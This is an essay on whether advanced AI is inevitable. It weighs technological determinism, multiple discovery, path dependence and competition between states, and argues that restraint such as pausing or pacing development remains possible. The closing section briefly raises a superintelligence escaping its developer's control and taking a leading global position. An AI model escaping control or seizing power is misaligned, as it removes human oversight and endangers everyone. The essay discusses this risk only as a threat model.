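# Is advanced AI inevitable? The case for deliberate restraint in developing it

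## What it means to call a technology inevitable

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Some people who build or study such systems say advanced AI will arrive whatever anyone decides, so debating whether to develop it is pointless. Others say companies and governments are choosing to develop it and could instead slow down, build only some kinds of system, or stop. The disagreement is partly about AI and partly about the older question of how much control people have over the technologies they invent.

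Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a blunt case for inevitability in *The future of AI is already written*, which they published in October on the website of Mechanize, a company that was recruiting engineers to speed up the automation of work. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation, at least to a first approximation. Whatever people choose now, they will end up with much the same technologies, reached "in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way". The essay compares humanity to a stream running into a valley rather than to a ship's captain, because people can put barriers in the way but the water still reaches the valley floor. It gives three reasons: inventors often arrive at the same invention independently, civilisations with no contact developed similar tools and institutions, and countries that refuse a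 decisive technology fall behind those that adopt it.

They conclude that AI developers have no real choice between building tools that assist workers and building agents that replace them. A robotic arm helps a cleaner work faster but still requires someone in the room, whereas a thousand autonomous robots could clean a thousand rooms unattended. They argue that the same logic applies to virtually every job, so full automation will prevail. They welcome this because they expect it to bring medical cures and material abundance.

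The journalist Garrison Lovely had argued the opposite that July in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025). He was arguing against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", and against effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement whose manifesto likens progress to a ratchet that turns only one way. In the extract he reprinted in his newsletter, Obsolete, Lovely answers that technology comes from deliberate human choices. He says that powerful forces influence those choices, but that people can shape these forces and have done so before. He writes that no technology is inevitable, not even artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for roughly human-level AI.

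Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. A system could be one without being the other. For example, software no cleverer than an average office worker might transform the economy if it were cheap enough to run in millions of copies. The companies in the best position to build either are the frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models of their time. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, is one. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance there, told 80,000 Hours in February 2025 that AI was still a small fraction of the economy, though his team was already testing models for dangerous capabilities. That October, Barnett and colleagues still expected AI to assist workers in the short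 run, because its capabilities were limited. Both remarks predate the models of 2026 and are a poor guide to what those models can do.

### Four claims in one word

A person who calls a technology inevitable may be making any of four claims. The existence claim is that the technology will exist someday. The timing claim is that it will arrive by about a certain date. The form claim is that it will take a certain shape, such as AI agents that replace workers. The no-choice claim is that nobody's decisions affect whether, when or in what form it arrives.

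The existence claim can be true while the rest are false. The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, mentions the steam engine that Hero of Alexandria devised in antiquity. Steam did eventually drive mills, but anyone who saw Hero's device and predicted steam mills within a generation would have been wrong by well over a thousand years. A working engine needs large iron cylinders that fit their pistons, and nobody could make them yet.

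No one decided on that delay, but public policy helped determine when and where interchangeable parts were adopted. Manufacturers introduced the system in France and then, independently, in England, but according to Heilbroner it caught on in neither country, for lack of government interest or a market. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and no guild traditions stood in the way. Its eventual adoption is consistent with the existence claim.

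To illustrate how societies can influence a technology's form, Dafoe borrows a case from Thomas Hughes, a historian of energy systems. Britain long kept small local power stations, which Hughes thought suited the country's idea of democracy. It adopted more of a national grid around the Second World War, when the local system had become too costly. Britain had electricity throughout, but political preference shaped the system for decades before cost did. The case seems to be a problem both for the view that a technology's form is inevitable and for the view that societies can choose it freely.

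The best support for the timing claim comes from computing. Dafoe points out that important ideas behind neural networks, the type of program current AI is based on, came long before they were of much use, because computing was too expensive. Once computing became cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, so a very late breakthrough was also unlikely. This argument supports a likely period for the breakthrough rather than a specific date. That period begins when chips become cheap and plentiful, which governments and companies can partly influence.

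Once the four claims are separated, Lovely and Barnett and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest. Barnett and colleagues assert the claims about existence and form, but they concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. They hold only that people cannot forgo it altogether if it offers quick and overwhelming advantages. They also end by arguing that delaying automation would be a mistake, which would be pointless if nobody could delay it. Their essay therefore contradicts the strongest version of the claim that people have no choice.

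Lovely's evidence bears on more than one claim. He recounts in The Guardian how biologists in the 1970s first banned and then regulated experiments on recombinant DNA, which affected the timing of that research and the safeguards around it but did not prevent it. His other case, human cloning, is better evidence against the existence claim. Barnett and colleagues reply that one generation is too short a test, particularly for a technology that would take decades or longer to give anyone a competitive advantage. That reply is fair, but it exposes a weakness in the existence claim. Because the claim has no date, no amount of waiting can refute it, and it gives a government little help in deciding what to do this decade.

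People who claim we have no choice tend not to say whose choice they mean. Barnett and colleagues write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution or to wait for others to start it. This is plausible for a single company, since others would carry on if Mechanize closed. But their claim about the course of civilisation concerns everybody's choices together, and a group can decide what no single member can, as voters do in an election. To support that broader claim, they need a further premise, that developers and governments cannot agree to hold back jointly. The usual reason for believing this is competition.

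### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gives a more careful version of the existence claim, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. He conjectures that, unless research and development more or less stop, people will eventually gain all the "important basic capabilities" that any possible technology could give them. A possible technology is one consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

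He reasons that if funders ignore a line of research but science in general continues, people will eventually reach the same capability by an indirect route, or better instruments and understanding will make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. On this view, funding decisions affect which capabilities come sooner, but not which ones are eventually developed.

Some versions of the conjecture are looser than Bostrom's. The wiki entry *Technological completion conjecture* applies it to "all technological capabilities allowed by the laws of physics", whereas Bostrom's wording covers only the important and basic ones. A capability is something people can do, such as fly or cure an infection, so the conjecture does not imply that every conceivable flying machine or drug will exist.

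Bostrom says that the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so hard to reach that even endless effort would fail. Or people might be able to develop a technology and never do so, even though research continues on everything else. Those who want to renounce a technology for good are hoping for this second possibility, so a reader who accepts the conjecture must reject their hope, at least for important basic capabilities. A reader can also accept the conjecture but doubt that its condition, continued research, will always hold. Bostrom allows that a reader may find the underlying idea plausible without thinking it strictly true.

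Even a reader who accepts the whole conjecture cannot use it to predict when a technology will arrive. Bostrom writes that in a re-run of history, the Industrial Revolution might have happened at another time or place, or a slow trickle of invention might have replaced it. He compares prediction to following a traveller: we may not know where she will be after one hour but still know where she will be after five. The conjecture also leaves open the order in which capabilities arrive, the laws in force when they do, and whether people use them at all, and Bostrom thinks the results may depend on all of these. His view differs from that of Barnett and colleagues, who say that order and manner are roughly fixed too, a stronger claim that the conjecture does not support.

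The order in which technologies arrive matters because people can be harmed before safeguards exist. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which inventors could in principle have had ready before the car instead of decades after it. Cars would have ended up with seatbelts either way, but fewer people would have died in the meantime. Differential technological development means trying to arrange such sequences on purpose, by speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Dafoe considers the idea very important but doubts that it is easy to carry out. It requires finding two viable routes, one of which others are not already pursuing, and then predicting where each will lead. Even finding the routes is so difficult that an investor who could do it reliably would be rich.

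### Technological determinism since Marx

Historians and sociologists have debated these questions under the name technological determinism, a family of views that technology develops by its own logic or shapes society more than society shapes it. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives society the feudal lord and the steam-mill the industrial capitalist. Smith credits Heilbroner's essay with reviving the debate among historians of technology.

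Heilbroner drew two questions from Marx's remark. One was whether technologies follow a fixed sequence. He thought they do, and gave three pieces of evidence: different people often make the same invention at about the same time; technology seldom leaps ahead, and nobody in 1700, for example, was trying to extract power from the atom; and experts can foresee in broad outline what will be possible in 25 or even 50 years. He explained the pattern by two constraints, what people know and what their industries can make. By this account, Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator failed in the nineteenth century because it came too early. Heilbroner called his evidence suggestive but not proof. He also limited the claim to societies that want to develop a technology of production, which many have not wanted to do.

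He was more guarded on the other question, whether a given technology brings a given social order with it. Machinery determines what kind of workforce a factory needs and how managers supervise the workers, but the Soviet Union and the United States had different politics despite having similar machines. He settled for what the philosopher William James called "soft determinism".

In the part of his essay most relevant to AI, the ending, Heilbroner argued that technology looks like an independent force in a particular historical period, when markets and science have set technical change loose while "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary". If he was right, the appearance of inevitability is partly a symptom of weak institutions, and stronger ones would reduce it. Barnett and colleagues attribute inevitability to physics and incentives, which leave institutions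 able to do little except delay technology. Both essays cite simultaneous invention and the orderly sequence of inventions as evidence, but these would be expected under either account. A record of how much institutions have achieved when they tried to control technology would help to decide between the two.

A decade after Heilbroner, the political theorist Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) examined the idea of technology out of control as a theme in political thought. Dafoe groups Winner with Lewis Mumford, who wrote of "the Machine" as a force that people merely serve, and Jacques Ellul, who held that people do choose, but under the pressure of what works best. In Dafoe's reading, these writers treated technology almost as an agent. A later generation, the social constructivists, objected that nobody encounters technology in this abstract sense. When they studied inventions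 closely, they found many dead ends and people with interests and rival visions. Nothing had settled in advance what the bicycle or the aeroplane would look like. The constructivists won the argument within the field so thoroughly that when Dafoe began his doctorate at Cornell and wanted to explain large historical patterns, his department told him that no serious scholar was a determinist.

Dafoe distinguishes several views that are called technological determinism but have little in common. In what he calls technological politics, people build their political aims into things. The straight boulevards of Paris, for example, made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Technological momentum is the inertia of large systems, such as American cities that spread out for the car and cannot easily go back. A third view, drawn from Winner, stresses unintended consequences, in which neither structure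 nor choice directs history and people are repeatedly surprised by what happens. The mechanism Dafoe himself proposes is military and economic competition, which over time weeds out societies that decline useful technologies.

Two kinds of determinist would give opposite advice on restraint. Those who believe technologies gain momentum have a reason to act early, while a system is still small and easy to redirect, but those who believe competition drives technology expect rivals to undo most such efforts. Dafoe leans towards the second view and suspects that scholars often overstate how much early choices lock in later technology.

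He also tries to reconcile determinism with constructivism. Scholars who study decisions up close tend to find choice, while those who study centuries tend to find structure. Both can be right, just as wind and thrown stones explain ripples on the sea while the Moon drives the tides. For AI, this leaves out the timescales in between. A ten-year delay would hardly show over centuries, where determinism works best, but it could matter a great deal to the people living through it.

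### Pacing, pause and relinquishment

Restraint is any deliberate decision to develop a technology more slowly, in part, or not at all. Pacing limits the speed of development without stopping it. A pause stops a defined activity, such as training models above a certain size, for a set time or until developers meet a condition. Relinquishment is restraint with no intended end. Usage varies. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the researcher Matthijs Maas uses "restraint" only for indefinite withholding and otherwise uses "delay".

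If true, the existence claim rules out relinquishment but not pacing or pauses. A rigid timing claim would rule those out too. The form claim counts against partial restraint, such as building AI tools but refusing to build autonomous agents. Only the no-choice claim would rule out every form of restraint, and it is the hardest of the four to defend.

Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, made an early and famous call for relinquishment. Joy, a cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, stressed that he was not a Luddite. Robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology alarmed him because their products could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a single robot or engineered organism can become many. Nuclear weapons had also required, at least for a time, rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas the new technologies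 would require only knowledge, which put mass destruction within reach of small groups. Joy did not believe that shields against such dangers would work, and, as Maas recounts, the only realistic alternative he saw was "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous".

Joy also noticed that the danger builds up through small advances, each sensible by itself. This offers another explanation of why a technology can seem inevitable: no one ever faces a decision about the whole. Ray Kurzweil (2000), the inventor whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied within months in *Promise and Peril* that the developments were inevitable. But he also recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight, so he too believed that people could influence how the technologies arrived.

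For AI, Maas ties the case for relinquishment to the odds of alignment, which means making advanced systems act in accordance with human values. Someone who thinks safe alignment is astronomically unlikely has reason to want the technology given up permanently. Most of the thinkers he discusses, who attach great weight to the distant future, want advanced AI to exist eventually because it could bring wealth and scientific progress and help protect against other catastrophes. An argument against delay would have to convince them that nobody can change when AI arrives or that the extra years would do no good, not just that it will arrive some day.

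## Whether inventions arrive whoever makes them

Much of the case for inevitability rests on multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same discovery or invention. Knowledge and tools accumulate until a new device becomes possible. According to the argument, several people who share that knowledge then see the same next step, so if one of them gives up or dies young, another will make the invention.

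Barnett and colleagues illustrate this with aluminium, the jet engine and the telephone. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain each built a jet engine, and by this account the two engines first ran a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone. The same day, Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice of intent to apply for a patent, covering an almost identical design. The patent office recorded Bell's application as the fifth filing that day and Gray's caveat as the thirty-ninth.

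### Counting multiple discoveries

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions that more than one person had made independently at about the same time. In most cases the inventors made them within the same decade, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor, though nobody can know in advance what it will be.

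The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, with a collection of about 260 cases (later writers give 261 or 264). He held that multiples are the normal pattern and that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. This is hard to test, because whenever only one person has made a discovery, a follower of Merton can say that somebody else would have made it later. Merton seems to have seen this difficulty, since *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes him calling his own hypothesis "apparently incorrigible". He also thought it a mistake to choose between explaining science by genius and explaining it by social conditions, so his view does not fit well with the claim that individuals make no difference.

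In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy objects that such lists show that several people can have the same idea, but not how often this happens, because nobody compiled them from a full survey of ideas. Two studies from 2025 are attempts to get better evidence, one from scientific papers and the other from inventions.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched for multiples among more than 40 million journal articles. They used the disruption index, which measures how far a paper has replaced the work it builds on:

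D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Here Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ is the number that cite both, and Nₖ is the number that cite only the references. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 10 cite it along with its references and 30 cite only the references, D is 0.5. A high score means later researchers mostly cite the new paper instead of the older work. When several high-scoring papers replace the same older paper, Li and colleagues count them as a multiple discovery. For instance, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems within a few years of Gödel's paper, using quite different methods.

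To check that the index picks out rival answers to the same problem, Li and colleagues looked at the top 2% of papers. These shared a field with their most-cited reference 62% of the time, against 1.5% by chance. They then grouped 12,564 papers with high scores and at least 100 citations by the older paper each had displaced. Merton's model assumed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent events produce when they happen at a steady average rate, but they found a long tail, in which a few older papers had many successors. They still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, and that funding and collaboration affect only how and when breakthroughs come.

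The long tail seems to support a narrower claim, that some problems attract many researchers and would be solved without any one of them, while many others attract hardly anyone. Citation data are also a poor guide to whether two discoveries were independent. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) used a different method, looking for pairs of papers that later scientists use in the same way, and found 18,417 candidates. Of 80 of the most heavily cited candidates, 64 did report simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of these the same authors had spread their findings over several papers, which left only 34 that were independent.

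In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025) took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 that Wikipedia lists as historically important and looked for other people who had plausibly worked on each one independently. He found some parallel effort for 105 of them, or 55%. That figure includes serious attempts that failed and workable mechanisms that were only described, such as a kind of transistor that Julius Lilienfeld patented in 1926 but almost certainly could not have built with the materials of the time. In 72 cases, or 38%, more than one inventor succeeded or nearly did. For example, seven men in four countries, unknown to one another, discovered stainless steel. The rate hardly varied between types of invention and showed no clear trend over time.

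Potter tried to leave out copies. Thomas Hancock, for example, began working on vulcanised rubber only after he obtained a sample of Charles Goodyear's. But Potter generally trusted historians who described two efforts as independent, and he made many judgement calls. He was unsure whether Gray's work on the telephone was a serious attempt or only a description. He also dates the first jet engines to 1938 and 1939, later than Barnett and colleagues do, though both accounts place the engines close together in time.

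Potter's count probably understates how replaceable inventors are in one respect. Once a good light bulb is on sale, other inventors have less reason to finish their own, so an invention with a single successful inventor may have had several potential ones. But his sample is also biased in the other direction, because it contains only famous inventions, and more people work on important problems.

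### The chance of reinvention

Anyone considering restraint would benefit from knowing how long an invention would have been delayed if its inventor had never tried to make it. Clancy approaches this question by estimating how often researchers independently make the same discovery at about the same time, which he tentatively puts at 2–3% of scientific work. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If respondents were on average halfway through their projects, about 2.5% of projects would end that way. In structural biology, researchers deposit almost every protein model in a shared database, often before publication, so outsiders can see when two teams have been working on the same one, as happened with 2.9% of proteins.

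Patent data give a much lower figure. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else had applied first, so officials had to settle rival claims. They decided 1,329 such disputes between 1998 and 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications from a similar period, which gives a rate of 0.02%. Potter's essay misreports this share of applications as 0.02% a year.

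Clancy also estimates that inventors independently reinvent at most about 8% of patented inventions over the following decade. Of 1.4 million American patents, examiners cited roughly 14% within about ten years as grounds for rejecting a later application as not new. From other data, he reckons that at most 57% of such rejections are serious enough to defeat an application, which gives the 8%. He hesitates to put much weight on the result. It could be too high, because some applicants may have copied the earlier patent, or too low, because many would-be inventors search the records, find that their idea is taken and never apply.

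Taken literally, a rate of 8% per decade would make inventions easy to lose. If the rate stayed constant, the chance that somebody reinvented something within 50 years would be about 34% (1 − 0.92⁵). The chance would reach one half after about 83 years, which is the median wait. The table applies the same arithmetic to other rates that Clancy considers.

| Assumed constant rate | Chance of reinvention within 20 years | Within 50 years | Median wait |
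|---|---|---|---|
| 8% per decade (ceiling for patents) | 15% | 34% | 83 years |
| 2% a year (low figure for papers) | 33% | 64% | 34 years |
| 3% a year (high figure for papers) | 46% | 78% | 23 years |
| 10% a year (illustration for important ideas) | 88% | over 99% | 7 years |

The rates for papers assume that a project takes one year, which Clancy thinks is optimistic. If it takes two, the waits are about twice as long.

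Clancy thinks the bottom row may be closer to the truth for ideas that look important in advance. In structural biology, the most popular group of similar proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. He infers that central discoveries are fairly sure to be made by someone, but that more peripheral ones are not. The ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Potter is less worried because multiples are still common in his list, which includes inventions of that kind, though he calls this weak evidence.

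Advanced AI is extremely unlike a typical patented invention. Several well-funded companies are pursuing much the same aim and expect enormous rewards, and when one gets ahead, the others tend to catch up quickly. A rate of 8% per decade is almost useless for estimating how long AI would take if one frontier developer closed, and even 10% a year is probably much too low. The argument from multiple discovery is right that one company cannot prevent advanced AI by declining to build it.

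### How soon inventions follow their prerequisites

Barnett and colleagues also claim that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites are in place. Their example from AI is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They infer from the revenue of the chip company Nvidia that enough computing power for a model of that level became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 about two years later, in 2022.

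History since 1900 gives them some support. The blog (Roughly) Daily reproduces an analysis of major inventions up to 1970, which compares when each was made with when it would first have been straightforward to make. Of the 60 inventions made after 1900, three-quarters appeared within ten years of becoming straightforward and none took longer than 50. Of the 30 inventions on the list that took more than a century, 29 date from before 1900. *Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long to invent X?"*, from The Roots of Progress, gives the bicycle and the cotton gin as examples of inventions that seem to have come much later than they could have.

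The trend may be somewhat exaggerated, because a list of inventions omits anything that people could have made by 1970 but had not. GPT-4 is also a single case. Its main prerequisite, chips, did not accumulate by itself, as knowledge might. Companies decided to make the chips, and Nvidia's revenue is money that its customers decided to spend. A short gap between the arrival of the chips and the training of the model therefore shows only how fast a determined company could use them.

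### Societies that developed apart

The technology writer Kevin Kelly admits in *Progression of the Inevitable* that no one can indisputably prove technological inevitability without a time machine to rerun history. He offers three kinds of evidence instead: trends that continue despite attempts to shift them, inventions that several people make independently, and continents that had little or no contact but developed technologies in a similar order.

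When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation had developed separately from his for over 10,000 years. Yet both civilisations had irrigated agriculture, cities laid out in grids around public plazas, currency, the concept of zero, monumental stone buildings, hereditary nobles and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer from these similarities that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and compare this to the camera-like eye, which evolved separately in vertebrates and cephalopods.

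This list includes only similarities, and it would be easy to list differences too. Barnett and colleagues name the wheel among the technologies that distant civilisations developed independently, but according to Macmillan's *Trade and Technology*, a history textbook, societies in Mesoamerica and the Andes did not use wheeled transport before 1492. A determinist can reply that local conditions made it less useful there, and Barnett and colleagues accept that specifics vary with circumstances. But the more differences they explain this way, the less their theory helps predict which technologies a given society will have.

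Matthijs Maas has been collecting examples of divergence for a series on technological contingency and the future of AI. Navigators in the Marshall Islands used charts made of sticks as memory aids. Cahokia, in North America, became a complex, hierarchical society without any writing system. In *No True Scotland* (2026), Maas argues against dismissing such cases on the grounds that these societies were not real technological civilisations. He thinks none of the usual tests for a real one holds up. For example, if a society must have monumental buildings and a standing army to count, it is circular to conclude that all civilisations converge on them. Both are on the list of things the Aztecs and the Spanish shared.

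The historical record is also distorted because some materials survive better than others. In the second century, the Kushans built wooden towers at what is now Peshawar that were much taller than almost anything then standing in Rome, but lightning eventually burned them down. Stone lasts longer than wood, so historians who compare monuments tend to compare the societies that built in stone.

The objection Maas takes most seriously is that premodern societies are a poor guide to modern ones. In a later essay, Heilbroner argued that technical change before capitalism looks more contingent because no "economic force field" was guiding it. Maas answers that historians still disagree about what caused the industrial revolution, whether coal, dense populations, the printing press, a culture of improvement or something else. Until they agree, nobody can say which earlier technologies led towards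 it and which were dead ends. He grants that recent societies are a better guide, and asks only that historians consider the older cases, without claiming to know how much they should count. But AI companies work in just the kind of market Heilbroner had in mind, so although stick charts show that there is more than one way to navigate, they are weak evidence of whether a modern industry would leave a profitable method unused.

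Clancy describes two separations within modern science that are closer to the case of AI. During the First World War, scientists on each side largely lost access to the other side's journals, and the share of their citations that went to enemy papers fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers also grew less alike each year until the war ended. If discoveries were simply waiting for someone to make them, the two sides should have kept working along similar lines.

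The Cold War lasted much longer. The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow, and American mathematicians studied its subjects far less than their numbers would suggest. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet researchers had worked a great deal on similar problems. But it is far from clear that the separation did much harm to mathematics as a whole. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed the Iron Curtain, or people on both sides may have found them independently.

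### Path dependence

Path dependence is the degree to which early events determine which technologies come later. Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, introduces it with a thought experiment from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. Gould thought a tiny early change would send evolution on a radically different course.

Clancy finds good reasons to think technology is similar. Inventors often make new things by combining old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows very fast as components are added. With 100 components, there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible sets of three. People explore only some of these possibilities, and they do so haphazardly. A few of the options they find get an early lead, often by accident, and keep it because success attracts further investment.

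AI research may have its own example. In an online comment, Maas points to the "hardware lottery", computer scientist Sara Hooker's term for a line of research winning because it suits the available hardware. He adds that it was not really a permanent lock-in.

Clancy also sees limits to path dependence, because useful combinations may be a small share of the possible ones, scientists can probably discover the same laws of nature by many routes, and inventors, unlike evolution, can look ahead. He concludes that policy can probably do a lot to change the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major paradigms will tend to show up eventually, in one way or another. This conclusion is close to Bostrom's position, and it supports the existence claim but contradicts what Barnett and colleagues say about order and manner.

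Clancy's view has less clear implications for the choice between AI tools that assist workers and agents that replace them, since that choice could be a major paradigm or a detail. In an extract published by Gizmodo, Kelly writes that any invention that is possible will be invented more than once, but he calls this a trivial kind of inevitability because few inventions are widely adopted. In the more substantial sense, an inevitable technology must come to dominate its field. Simultaneous inventions, such as those of Hall and Héroult or Bell and Gray, are evidence only for the trivial kind. They may show that someone will build an autonomous agent, but they have no bearing on whether agents will take over most jobs. To argue that agents will, Barnett and colleagues have to rely on their economic claim that agents will outcompete people who use tools.

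Luke Drago disputes their conclusion about form in a reply that the Cosmos Institute published on 28 October 2025. He accepts that technological forces are powerful but thinks people can still steer them. He calls for an AI equivalent of renewable energy, meaning transformative AI that "keeps the future human". The comparison fits Clancy's view quite well, because a society that is certain to want electricity can still influence how its power stations generate it.

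### If every inventor stopped

In his chapter on convergence, Kelly (2010) reasons that if discoveries were inevitable, the people who make them would be interchangeable, and he reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton found that they are. Even if Simonton was right, it would not follow that an invention would still arrive if everyone who could make it stopped working on it.

Suppose ten teams each have an independent 20% chance of making a certain breakthrough this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. If one team closes, the chance is still 87%, so its founders could fairly say that quitting would achieve little. If all ten close, the chance is zero. Studies of multiple discovery all measure what happens while other people are still trying, so they don't show what would happen if everyone stopped.

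Merton himself wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Barnett and colleagues emphasise the accumulation, but attention is also a condition, and it depends on what people want and what somebody will pay for. Li and colleagues likewise say that breakthroughs are inevitable "under the right intellectual conditions", an important qualification for anyone who hopes to change those conditions.

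Relatively few people now control those conditions. The Bactra Review's *Turtles, Termites and Traffic Jams* contrasts earlier periods, when technology grew haphazardly, with the present, when a fairly small number of people hand out research funds. Ten teams that rely on the same few investors or chip suppliers are less independent than they look. If one team fails, another can replace it, but all ten could stop at once if they lost their shared source of money or equipment.

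In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit makes the related objection that Barnett and colleagues ignore the possibility that humanity could become better at acting together. He concedes that humanity is not very coordinated at present, but he sees a trend towards more coordination and argues that a civilisation able to act on its intentions could choose its path through the tree of possible technologies.

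A determinist can still reasonably reply that stopping every team does not erase what they have learned and that, as Bostrom argued, research in neighbouring fields keeps making the next attempt easier. A general halt could therefore delay an invention for as long as it lasted, but it would have to cover more and more people as the work became easier. Multiple discovery counts indirectly against restraint, because the more people who could make an invention on their own, the more of them have to hold back, and each will want some assurance that the others are doing the same.

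## Whether competition forces companies and states to build

A company that holds back while others go ahead may lose its customers, and a country that does so may lose its independence. Barnett and colleagues base part of their case on this danger. Even people who would rather leave the technology alone may adopt it because they fear what a rival could do with it.

### How rivalry narrows choice

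Dafoe calls this mechanism military-economic adaptationism. Seven of ten neighbouring states might equip their armies with a better gun while the other three refuse. Some of the refusers then lose territory, and the rest buy the gun to avoid the same loss. A historian looking at the region a century later would find the gun everywhere and might conclude that its spread was inevitable, although every state was free to refuse it at the start. Dafoe treats this as a special case of a wider theory in which many kinds of selection influence how societies and their technologies evolve. Where military and economic pressures are weak, the interests and rival visions that constructivists study should matter more.

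Companies and states that refuse a technology take time to lose, which fits Dafoe's view that the influence of structure is visible over centuries, while choice is visible at closer range. Rivalry also has to be intense to force adoption, since a secure or remote country can go without a useful technology for a long time. Somebody must also notice the advantage. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace suspects that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than commonly thought.

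Refusing a technology puts a company or state at a disadvantage only if a competitor adopts it, a further condition that also limited the argument from multiple discovery. If all ten states leave the gun alone, none of them suffers for it, so competition explains why joint restraint is fragile but does not show that it is impossible.

### Two centuries of technology adoption

Historical data support part of this account. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, followed 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, across nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They tested whether countries adopted technology faster when power was spread more evenly among states. In their theory, established domestic industries usually oppose new technology, and governments override that opposition when they fear a challenge from abroad. Such challenges are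 more likely when many states are of similar strength.

They measured the concentration of power with a standard index:

C = √[(Σπᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

Here n is the number of states and πᵢ is state i's share of the world's capabilities, averaged across its shares of population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. C is 0 if all states are equally strong and 1 if one state has all the capabilities. C ranged from 0.22 to 0.42 over the period.

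When C fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the expected rate of adoption rose by almost a third, from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. The relationship grew about 20% stronger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict. That is what one would expect if fear of rivals was part of the cause.

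Sweden's railways show how concern about defence can lead a state to build. For more than 25 years the Swedish parliament rejected proposals for state funding, and attempts to raise private capital failed. Opponents argued, among other things, that railways would spread cholera. In October 1853 the Crimean War broke out more than a thousand miles away, and foreign affairs dominated the next parliamentary session. Swedish politicians had known for years that trains could carry troops, but defence now seemed urgent. The government soon committed itself to large investments, which a future finance minister, Johan August Gripenstedt, defended by comparing railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s it was spending almost 15% of its revenue on building railways.

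Milner and Solstad's study is better evidence that countries will hurry to use AI once it exists than that they must hurry to develop it. They studied how existing technologies spread, and for these 20 they found no link between concentration and the pace of invention. They also suspect that their theory applies less well to the most advanced technologies, because a few powerful states can agree to keep those from everyone else. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology. Even for adoption, the study concerns speed, and countries still adopted new technology when rivalry was weaker, but more slowly. Sweden managed without railways for a generation, although they would eventually cut its freight rates by more than half.

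### When the holder cannot control the technology

Dafoe's mechanism also requires that the technology benefit whoever holds it. Sweden's railways benefited Sweden by carrying its troops and goods. An AI system that its developer could not control might benefit nobody. People might build a superintelligence by mistake even if it would probably destroy the world as soon as someone used it, but Grace argues that no deep economic force pulls them towards building it, any more than towards building a machine that spreads caviar on roads.

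If the damage fell only on the developer, competition would favour restraint, because cautious groups would outlast reckless ones. But a superintelligence could harm everyone. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that a country which gained a decisive advantage through superintelligence might come to lead the international order. If the system escaped control, it might take that position instead. Countries that had refused to build it would then suffer along with the one that built it, so competition would not favour the cautious.

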